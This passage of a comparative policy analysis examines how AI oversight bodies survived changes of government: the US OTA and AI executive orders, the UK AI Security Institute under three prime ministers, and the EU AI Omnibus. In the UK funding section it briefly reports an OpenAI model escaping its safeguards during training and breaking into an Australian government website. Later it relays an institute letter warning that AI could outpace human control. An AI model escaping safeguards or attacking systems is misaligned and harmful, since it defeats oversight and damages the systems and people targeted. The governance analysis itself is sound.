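Congress also commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening the existing agencies. The academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because it thought Congress had made clear that it wanted GAO to do the job. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, told Congress that after 25 years without a revival, he doubted there was enough support to sustain one.

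OTA's history also shows that H.R. 9363, the House bill to put the US centre into law, would not guarantee the centre's funding. Appropriators would still set its budget each year and could set it at zero.

### What Biden kept in 2021

In February 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. Nixon Peabody's *A look back on the executive branch artificial intelligence efforts* (2021) lists its five aims: more research funding, wider access to federal data and computing power, technical standards, a trained workforce and cooperation with allies. Executive Order 13960 followed in December 2020, a month after Trump lost the election. It set principles for federal agencies' use of AI and required them to publish inventories of their AI systems.

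Congress wrote the five aims into law in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it attached to the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. Within days the White House opened a National AI Initiative Office to coordinate AI research and policy across government. It said the act had "strong bipartisan support".

Biden took office on 20 January and revoked several of Trump's orders on regulation that same day, but he left both AI orders in force. The new office stayed open, and Lynne Parker, its founding director, remained until August 2022.

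The act had also instructed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023, two years into Biden's term. Later that year, Biden's Executive Order 14110 required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, whose duties included responsibilities that Trump's second order, Executive Order 13960, had created. The U.S. Code (2024) prints Biden's order as a note beneath the act that Congress had passed in the last weeks of Trump's first term.

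### The two handovers beside 2025

| | OTA, 1995 | Trump's AI policy, 2021 | Biden's AI policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, with money renewed each year | Two executive orders and a statute | Executive order; the US centre had no statute of its own |
| Cost of removal | Omission from a spending bill, then several close votes | A signature for the orders; an act or a funding cut for the rest | A signature for the order; a minister's decision for the centre |
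| Partisan content | Old accusations of bias, but defenders in both parties | Very little | High for the order, which the Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal |
| Result | Abolition in about nine months | Kept and extended | Order revoked at once; centre renamed and kept |

The strength of a body's legal basis does not predict these results well. OTA had the strongest and is the only body in the table that closed, while Trump's first-term orders had one of the weakest and survived. Difficulty of removal is no better a predictor, since Biden could have ended both orders with a signature. The incoming side's view of the policy matches the outcomes in 2021 and 2025 well. It matches 1995 less well, because many Republicans valued OTA and the new majority closed it anyway to show that it would start its cuts with Congress.

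Fast dismantling therefore predates the Trump years. Congress closed OTA in 1995 through an ordinary spending bill, under a president who did not oppose the agency, and this counts against the American hypothesis. The 2021 handover counts against the alternation hypothesis, because AI policy continued after the ruling party changed. Two cases are too few to show how often either outcome occurs, which would require statistical studies of many agencies.

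### Whether there was anything to contest in 2021

Biden may have kept these arrangements because they barely supervised anyone. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) lists continued American leadership in AI research as the initiative's first purpose. The office coordinated agencies and did not examine companies' models, so it was not an oversight body in the sense used here. NIST's framework was voluntary. A president who wanted more supervision could add it without removing anything.

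This objection is largely correct, so the 2021 handover cannot show whether an American oversight body would survive a change of government. Executive Order 13960 is a partial exception because it placed conditions on federal agencies' use of AI, and Biden tightened them. But because the conditions applied to agencies, no company had a reason to campaign against them.

The case is still evidence against the broader claim that each American president discards the previous one's AI policy. It also helps explain why Trump ended the requirement on companies in 2025 but kept the voluntary testing.

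Political agreement about a policy can also fade after the handover. NIST's framework came from a bipartisan act and drew little controversy when it appeared. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

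## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute under three prime ministers

Britain was the first country to change its governing party after founding an AI institute. Labour won the election of 4 July 2024, eight months after Rishi Sunak's Conservative government opened the AI Safety Institute. The new ministers could have closed it without Parliament's approval. They kept it but never gave it the legal powers they had planned. The bigger upheaval came two years later, when another Labour prime minister abolished the department that housed it.

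### A founding without legislation

The institute inherited its people from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to evaluate the most advanced models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, dated 2 November 2023, announced that the taskforce would become the new body, putting it on "a permanent footing". Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, continued as chair, and the taskforce's outside advisers also stayed.

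Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, set out the institute's design in a command paper, which a government can present to Parliament without a vote. No act of Parliament fixed the institute's duties. The government wrote that the institute would adjust its activities within a general mission of minimising surprise from advances in AI, so a later minister could change its priorities without changing the mission.

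In the launch announcement, the government also promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers that was to include new machines in Bristol and Cambridge.

The institute could not compel developers, so they had little reason to object to it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all praised it in the announcement. Critics saw the voluntary arrangement as a weakness. One told PoliticsHome that the Conservatives' approach was "reliant on the goodwill of AI companies", and that the country should not wait for companies to stop cooperating before legislating. The Conservatives had moved some way towards this view before they lost power. They had suggested rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to *Is the UK getting an AI bill*, a July 2024 commentary by the law firm Slaughter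 and May.

### Labour's missing AI law

Labour made that idea a commitment in its manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. According to Verdict (2024), Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, told the BBC that a Labour government would impose a "statutory code" requiring companies to share safety test data.

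The first sign of caution came in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which listed the laws the government planned to pass. *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024) committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Euronews (2024) noted that many people had expected a bill similar to the EU's AI Act.

Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* describes an early plan for the bill as a narrow measure on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. It would have legally required companies to submit their models to the institute for evaluation, which they now do voluntarily. In 2025 the government put this plan aside for a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Officials did not expect the new bill to be ready before the next King's Speech, which sources thought might come in May 2026.

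Ministers' answers in Parliament became vaguer over the same year. When an MP asked in March 2025 about giving the institute regulatory powers, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government still had an "ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a copy of the official record. When another MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This did not address the question, because the institute works on the few models that go beyond any one regulator's field. In October Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, also pointed to existing regulators and described the institute's role as scientific research, as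 Parallel Parliament shows.

In a Commons debate that December, a backbencher called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would introduce no AI bill that session, and asked for a stronger statutory remit for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the next session's bills, did not include an AI bill either (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). The government announced 37 other bills, including one that would allow businesses to test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026). Yet the government had itself indicated that frontier AI needed primary legislation, as an opinion article in Computer Weekly pointed out.

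Labour therefore kept the body it inherited but failed to deliver the rules it had promised. As a result, the institute did not gain the independence from ministers that arm's-length status would have provided. This fits the pressure hypothesis better than the alternation hypothesis, since the party that retreated from regulation had itself campaigned for it.

### The computers Labour cancelled

The new government did cancel other parts of its predecessor's AI policy. In August 2024, within a month of taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, made up of £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside the money.

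The decision did not affect the network's first phase, including the Bristol and Cambridge machines promised to the institute. But it reduced the computing power that British researchers, including the institute's, could expect later in the decade.

Labour reviewed the Conservatives' AI commitments and quickly dropped large ones, so inertia alone is a poor explanation for the institute's survival. But closing the institute would have saved little, because it cost a small fraction of the £1.3 billion cut. The cuts also had more to do with money than with hostility to the projects. In June 2025 the same government revived the Edinburgh computer with up to £750 million.

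### Whether the work changed in February 2025

In a press release on 14 February 2025, the government announced that the institute would stop focusing on bias and freedom of speech, and Kyle gave an assurance that its work "won't change". His assurance was fair except on bias. When the institute launched in 2023, the government said that it would explore "all the risks", beginning with social harms such as bias and misinformation, and the institute's founding paper suggested that researchers might build tools to analyse training data for bias.

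Hogarth supported the minister. He said that the institute had focused on security from the start and had built its team to evaluate serious risks to the public. If so, researchers may have had little work on bias to give up, and the institute mostly lost work that it might have done later.

The exclusion was also narrower than some of the reaction implied. The founding paper had listed privacy, manipulation and effects on democracy alongside bias as societal impacts to study, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not rule these out. The department did rule out freedom of speech, which was not among the paper's priorities for evaluation. The most likely reason is that ministers wanted to distance the institute from accusations of censorship, which were then prominent in American politics.

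In a letter ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. He said his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that systems are trustworthy, and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination. As he described them, neither would test the leading models for bias. Nobody clearly took over the evaluations the institute had once planned.

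The letter also shows that "security" covered more than criminals and hostile states. Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not ignore them. The new brief therefore kept loss of human control, the most contested item in Sunak's original brief. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly.

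The additions to the institute's work were more concrete than the cuts. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised this partnership, arguing that the most advanced AI systems have security weaknesses of their own that make them dangerous in defence work.

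British critics focused more on what the institute had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms it had earlier promised to tackle. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Both comments appeared in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

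Britain renamed the institute in the same week that it and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government said it refused because the text lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and left out harder questions about security. American influence is plausible, but Britain renamed its institute almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, so it was not copying that decision.

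On the day it renamed the institute, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and grow the economy. The institute tests Anthropic's models, among others. It was not a party to the agreement, but the institute and the unit that negotiated the agreement both answered to Kyle, who had an interest in good relations with the company. A statute separating the institute from the department would have reduced this conflict of interest.

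### Burnham abolishes the parent department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in February 2023. Most of its science and innovation policy went to an enlarged business department, and its digital services went to the culture department.

The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet dated 22 July, announced the move along with the transfer of AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. It also announced a new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce despite the similar name.

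The only reason the fact sheet gives for these transfers is to speed up the use of AI in public services. That is an odd reason to move a testing body, which suggests the institute moved because it belonged to the AI portfolio. Its closest colleagues would now be officials whose job is to get ministries to use more AI, though its old department had also promoted the technology.

Criticism began before Burnham had confirmed the plan. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, wrote that abolishing the department would be "a big mistake", according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*. The trade associations TechUK and Startup Coalition warned in a joint letter that abolition would slow several projects, including the institute. City AM quoted the criticism in its headline, *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Hogarth, whose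 staff were affected, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

The most detailed objections came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the department had just recovered from the disruption of being set up and now had to go through it again. She estimated that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity. She also thought AI policy had become harder to coordinate, because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which ran the government's digital service.

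In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) was similarly unsure who was in charge. The business department would handle frontier technologies, the culture department would oversee the government's own AI developers, and a unit at the centre of government would be responsible for the institute. Ball could not tell how much of this Narayan would supervise day to day. One consultant he spoke to did not expect to get any work done with the government before September or October.

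Ministers replied that AI now affects every department and should not be confined to one. Narayan also gained the right to attend Cabinet, which several technology executives welcomed in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. When the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones asked what the change would mean for the institute and other bodies, a minister answered with general remarks about the importance of science and AI, according to Computer Weekly. The Royal Statistical Society told Computer Weekly that Narayan's promotion was a good sign, but that the reorganisation might interrupt work on regulation.

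It is too early to measure any harm to the institute from the reorganisation, and the visible signs are small. The footer of a letter published on the institute's website on 30 November still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, gave up that full-time post and her job as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances, and nothing links it to the reorganisation. She became the institute's vice-chair and an adviser to the new taskforce, so the government kept some of her time.

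The change of leader in 2026 therefore disrupted the institute's surroundings more than the change of party in 2024 had. British prime ministers can create and abolish departments without an act of Parliament, and they often do, so a body without a statute is exposed to these changes whichever party governs. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* compares DSIT, which lasted just over three years, with an earlier department for universities and skills that lasted about two.

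### New money and the November warning

The institute's finances improved after the move. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, roughly twice its annual budget, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives no period for the £120 million, so the effect on annual spending is uncertain.

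Events had put pressure on ministers to act. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. News had emerged in September that an OpenAI model had escaped its safeguards during training and broken into an Australian government website. Conservatives had argued for more money well before these incidents. In April 2025 the Conservative peer Lord Kirkhope told the House of Lords that the institute "clearly needs resources", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

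The institute's purpose remained unsettled despite the extra money. The day before the announcement, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether such a body was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

A month later the institute played a central part in the prime minister's strongest statement on AI. Two of its directors briefed him on the growing risks in a four-page letter dated 29 November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026; Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

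The letter's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. The directors wrote that this had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed that AI might outpace efforts to supervise and restrain it if development continued unchanged, but said they were "highly uncertain". They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

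Some of the supporting evidence came from the institute's own tests. It had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to under five months, and it said the strongest models since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures support the claim that capabilities are growing quickly, but because they measure cyber tasks, they do not by themselves show that AI systems will soon design their successors. That may be why the directors stressed their uncertainty.

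Burnham then expanded the institute's role to include publishing details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, sharing its expertise with other countries and offering developers independent evaluations. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the Budget provided £500 million for cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is presumably part of this.

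None of these tasks came with new powers. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and "offered" them the institute's help. He promised to pass a bill that would tighten cyber-security rules for essential services such as energy and health, but it would still let model developers refuse the institute's tests. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted by ITPro, proposed making transparency a condition of doing business in Britain.

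The United Kingdom and the United States both moved their AI testers closer to the head of government in 2026, but they differed sharply on public reporting. US officials had already stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, while the British prime minister, Burnham, asked for a letter to be published that questioned whether anyone could keep advanced AI under control. But the letter also suited Burnham, who wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A finding that embarrassed him would be a harder test of the institute's freedom.

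### Three British AI bodies that did not last

Conservative governments set up three earlier AI bodies between 2018 and 2019, and Sunak's government closed or absorbed all of them before Labour took office.

| Body | Role | Set up | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council | Outside experts who advised ministers | 2019, under Theresa May | Sunak's government disbanded it in 2023 |
| Office for AI | Civil servants who coordinated AI policy | 2018, under May | By early 2024 it had become part of the science department's AI policy directorate |
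| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Advice and research on responsible use of data and AI | 2018, under May | Its independent board ended in September 2023; in February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit |

Only the AI Council clearly meets the definition of abolition. The Office for AI stopped being a separate unit, but its officials continued similar work in the same department. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation kept its staff and much of its function but lost its name and its outside board. Civil servants can continue a programme without such a board, but they can't criticise their own minister in public as easily as outside board members can.

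As with the institute, ministers said when they founded the centre that they intended to give it a statutory basis, and they never did. The centre's fate also affected the work on bias. The institute's founding paper of November 2023 named the centre among the organisations whose research the institute would use when studying social harms, but three months later the centre no longer existed under that name. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which Kyle cited in 2025 as a home for work on bias, was a competition the centre had launched in its last months.

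These bodies gave advice and did not test companies' models, so they are not close matches for the institute. They are still a useful comparison because they had the same weak legal basis, and the party that created them also ended them, with no election involved. The most likely causes are the creation of a single science department in February 2023, which made separate units look redundant, and Sunak's growing interest in the most powerful models.

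### Why the institute survived

Four explanations are plausible, and the older bodies help to test them. The first is cross-party support. Labour wanted to strengthen the institute in 2024, and at least one Conservative peer asked for more money for it a year later. Its people also worked easily across party lines. Hogarth has chaired it under all three prime ministers, and Henry de Zoete, who signed the November letter, was Sunak's adviser on AI when the institute opened.

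Cross-party support explains why nobody attacked the institute after the election, but such support is not enough to ensure a body's survival. The AI Council and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had no obvious enemies in either party, yet neither survived. The 2024 handover was also an easy test because the incoming party agreed with the institute's purpose. The institute's survival is therefore little evidence of how it would fare under a government that disagreed.

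Scarce expertise better distinguishes the institute from the older bodies. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* describes the institute's staff as mostly technical experts. The government moved the Office for AI's policy officials to another directorate, and outside advisers can return to their main jobs. A team that can test an unreleased model is much harder to rebuild once its members have left for companies that pay more. That gave ministers a reason to keep the researchers, but they could have done so while closing the institute, for example by moving the team to the National Cyber Security Centre.

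The institute's usefulness to national security explains well what happened after the handover, when it lost a subject with little connection to security, gained partners in defence and policing, and received extra money during a run of cyber incidents. It explains less well why the institute survived the handover itself, because Labour had already kept it for seven months before renaming it. Still, the Conservatives had made the security argument from the beginning, claiming in the institute's founding paper that only governments could evaluate national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

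The British evidence cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of security, because the same people provide both. A body of experts with scarce skills but no security role, or a security body staffed by generalists, would help to do so, but Britain has had neither in AI.

The fourth explanation is the institute's lack of power over companies. This is not sufficient, because the three older bodies had no power over companies either. Whether it is necessary is unknown, since Britain has never given an AI body authority over developers and then changed its government. There is a hint that it may be, because ministers repeatedly found money and new tasks for the institute while Labour's bill, the one plan to make companies submit to its tests, stalled.

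A voluntary institute can also be useful to ministers who do not want to legislate. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that when a peer urged safety controls on superintelligent AI in January 2026, a minister replied that the government took the institute's advice "very seriously". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* shows that Narayan named the institute first when asked in the Commons that May how the government was ensuring responsible development. This usefulness gives any government a reason to keep the institute open, and a weaker reason to give it powers.

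When British testers temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026, that arrangement gave them no legal way to demand it back.

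## European Union: delayed obligations and a stronger AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has a legal right to demand access to models, which the British institute lacks. The AI Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026, added to the office's powers and postponed the most demanding obligations of the EU's AI Act by up to sixteen months.

### An election without a handover

Voters elect the European Parliament, which passes laws together with the Council, made up of the 27 national governments. The European Commission drafts the laws and enforces some of them. The election of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, as liberals and Greens lost seats and nationalist parties gained them. But the centre-right European People's Party remained the largest group, and Parliament gave the party's candidate, Ursula von der Leyen, a second term as Commission president. Her new team took office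 that December.

Von der Leyen's first Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and her second asked to postpone parts of it in 2025. With no change of leader or party, she was not undoing a rival's work, so the alternation hypothesis cannot explain the delay.

The Commission's priorities had changed, however. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's weak competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. He argued that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. Von der Leyen's second Commission then made simpler rules for business one of its main goals.

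### The liability proposal

The first AI measure the Commission dropped was its proposed AI liability directive, which had never become law. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI systems. A job applicant rejected by faulty software, for example, may find it almost impossible to prove how the software failed. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty led to the harmful result, unless the company showed otherwise.

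In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was handling the proposal in Parliament, objected that only large technology companies would benefit. The announcement came in the same week that the American vice-president, speaking in Paris, attacked EU digital rules, but the proposal had already been stuck for more than two years.

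A revised product liability directive, passed in 2024, fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would do little for a job applicant who suffered discrimination.

Withdrawing the directive took no power from any oversight body, because courts would have applied it. The Commission did not need a vote, since it can withdraw a proposal that the other institutions have not yet adopted. It could not do the same with the AI Act, which was already law.

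### From proposal to law in eight months

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its plan to amend the act. The plan dealt mainly with high-risk systems, which are used where mistakes can seriously harm people, as in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and medical devices. The act requires providers of these systems to manage risks, check training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Most of these obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026.

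The Commission wanted to tie the new start date to the availability of technical standards. Obligations for stand-alone systems would begin six months after the Commission decided that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. For systems built into products already covered by EU safety laws, they would begin twelve months after that decision, and no later than 2 August 2028. This would have given the Commission considerable control over when the rules began.

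On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members put in fixed dates to give companies legal certainty. The final law fixed the start of the obligations at the Commission's latest possible dates, so they can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

Members also asked for a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn pictures of real people into nude images. The Commission's proposal did not include one. The ban was added to the law after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

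Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a common text on 7 May. Member states' ambassadors approved it within a week (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). On 2 June, Parliament's two responsible committees backed it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026).

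Support had shrunk by the final vote in Parliament on 16 June, when 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. Fewer than two in three of the members taking part supported the final text, down from almost nine in ten for the plan in March. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the nationalist group Patriots for Europe refused to back the compromise and that most French liberals and Socialists abstained. Discontent therefore came from both sides of the chamber, but the vote totals do not show how many of those who abstained found the text too lax and how many too strict.

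The Council approved the law on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

Parliament and the Council made the Commission's plan stricter in several places. The Commission had wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and to have governments encourage training instead. The final law keeps a milder duty for companies to support such training. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that are used in a sensitive area but that they judge not to be high-risk. Providers must still register these systems, but with less information. Lawmakers shortened a grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four.

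The final law loosens the rules for AI in machinery. The Commission's proposal amended two existing regulations, and the final law also amends a third, which covers machines such as industrial robots. AI in machinery now falls mainly under that regulation, and the Commission must add AI safety requirements to it that provide a similar level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for other AI in regulated products.

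### What lawmakers delayed and what they kept

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautioned companies against treating the law as a general pause in AI regulation. Lawmakers left the dates of several major obligations unchanged and added new prohibitions.

| Obligation | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit checks | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
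| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

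The unchanged date for general-purpose models matters most for the comparison with Britain and the United States, because their institutes test these models. Developers of the largest models must still assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission's power to fine them started on 2 August 2026, as planned.

National Law Review counts two new prohibitions, one on intimate images and one on child abuse material. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists them together as the ninth practice the act forbids. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users are liable only if they use AI to produce such material. The rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

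The postponement of the high-risk obligations will also permanently exempt some systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the obligations start does not have to comply unless its provider later makes significant changes to the design. The delay extends this exemption to high-risk systems that companies put on the market during the additional months. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a single unit sold before the start date exempts later units of the same type and model.

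A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. Many systems will lose the exemption because software companies update their products often. But the rule gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make a product safer. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are redesigned.

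### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Act already gave the Commission sole authority over general-purpose models. It left most AI systems, meaning the products companies build on these models, to national authorities. The AI Omnibus moves an important group of these products to the AI Office.

The AI Office is now the only supervisor of systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or a sister company's. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and much of finance.

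The office received powers over these systems similar to those of a competition regulator. It can order a company to hand over information, explain its system and give access to it. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the office can make binding. The office can fine a company that breaks its commitments or the act itself. For continuing violations, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. It can also have a system withdrawn from the market. Companies can challenge these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

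Two duties limit how much the office can keep private. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected violation, it must say within four months that it will act or explain why it won't. It must also publish its decisions on violations and commitments, with the names of the companies and any penalties. The US centre had no such duty when its reports stopped. But the EU publication duty covers only formal decisions, so the office could test a model, find a danger, settle the matter informally and publish nothing.

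The AI Office's funding is less certain than its legal authority. Parliament and the Council wrote into the act that the office must have "adequate resources", and they called for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But they named no sum, and the clause does not change the EU's normal budget procedure. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but it must pay for the investigation first.

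By the measures used for the other bodies, the AI Office therefore gained a wider mandate, far stronger powers and a new duty to publish in 2026. Until December 2027, however, it can enforce the prohibitions and the transparency duties for the systems it supervises, but not the postponed high-risk obligations.

The office is also less independent than its powers suggest, because its decisions are legally the Commission's. Commissioners who want investment from technology companies, or a trade agreement with Washington, have authority over the officials who investigate those companies. The statute makes it hard to take the powers away from the Commission but does little to protect the officials from their superiors.

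### Late standards or industry pressure

According to its regulation, the European Union delayed the obligations because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late, and because keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

The argument about standards is strong. The act sets general requirements, such as an appropriate level of accuracy for high-risk systems. Standards translate these into specific tests and documents, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept, which is hardest for small companies with few lawyers. European standards organisations were due to deliver the standards in April 2025 but missed the deadline.

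But the Commission was partly responsible for the gap. The act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing, and the regulation lists delays in those specifications and in guidance among the reasons for postponing the obligations.

Critics saw the changes as deregulation under pressure from industry. In July 2025 the heads of more than 45 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but less than five months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations condemned the wider package of digital changes as the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

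The timing fits the critics' account, but it also fits the official one, because the missing standards became harder to ignore as August 2026 approached. The contents of the law are better evidence. Missing standards cannot explain why lawmakers softened the duty to train staff or changed the definition of a safety component, which decides whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Under the new wording, AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance no longer has a "safety function". Lawmakers justified these changes by citing the burden on companies and the need for clearer rules, which is closer to what industry had asked for.

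The law also adds a prohibition and strengthens the regulator, so it is not simply deregulation. Some companies may welcome the stronger AI Office because one supervisor in Brussels is easier to deal with than 27 national ones, though probably few of them asked for inspections and daily penalties.

A third group thinks too little changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. Unlike the civil society groups, she believes the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers should have reduced those demands instead of postponing them.

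Raposo's word "cosmetic" is mostly right for stand-alone systems. From December 2027, a company that launches new hiring software will have to meet much the same requirements that would have applied from August 2026. The word fits less well for machinery, which moved to a different law, and for systems that will be exempt because they reached the market during the delay.

The EU's record gives the pressure hypothesis some support, because rules weakened without a change in the head of government. Pressure for competitiveness delayed obligations on thousands of ordinary products. But the record also shows a limit of the hypothesis, because the same institutions tightened control in response to concern about the largest AI companies and abusive images.

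### Germany's enforcement authority after Scholz

Germany changed the party leading its government while preparing to enforce the AI Act. Olaf Scholz's Social Democrats lost the election of February 2025, and Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in May. The Social Democrats stayed in government as the junior coalition partner.

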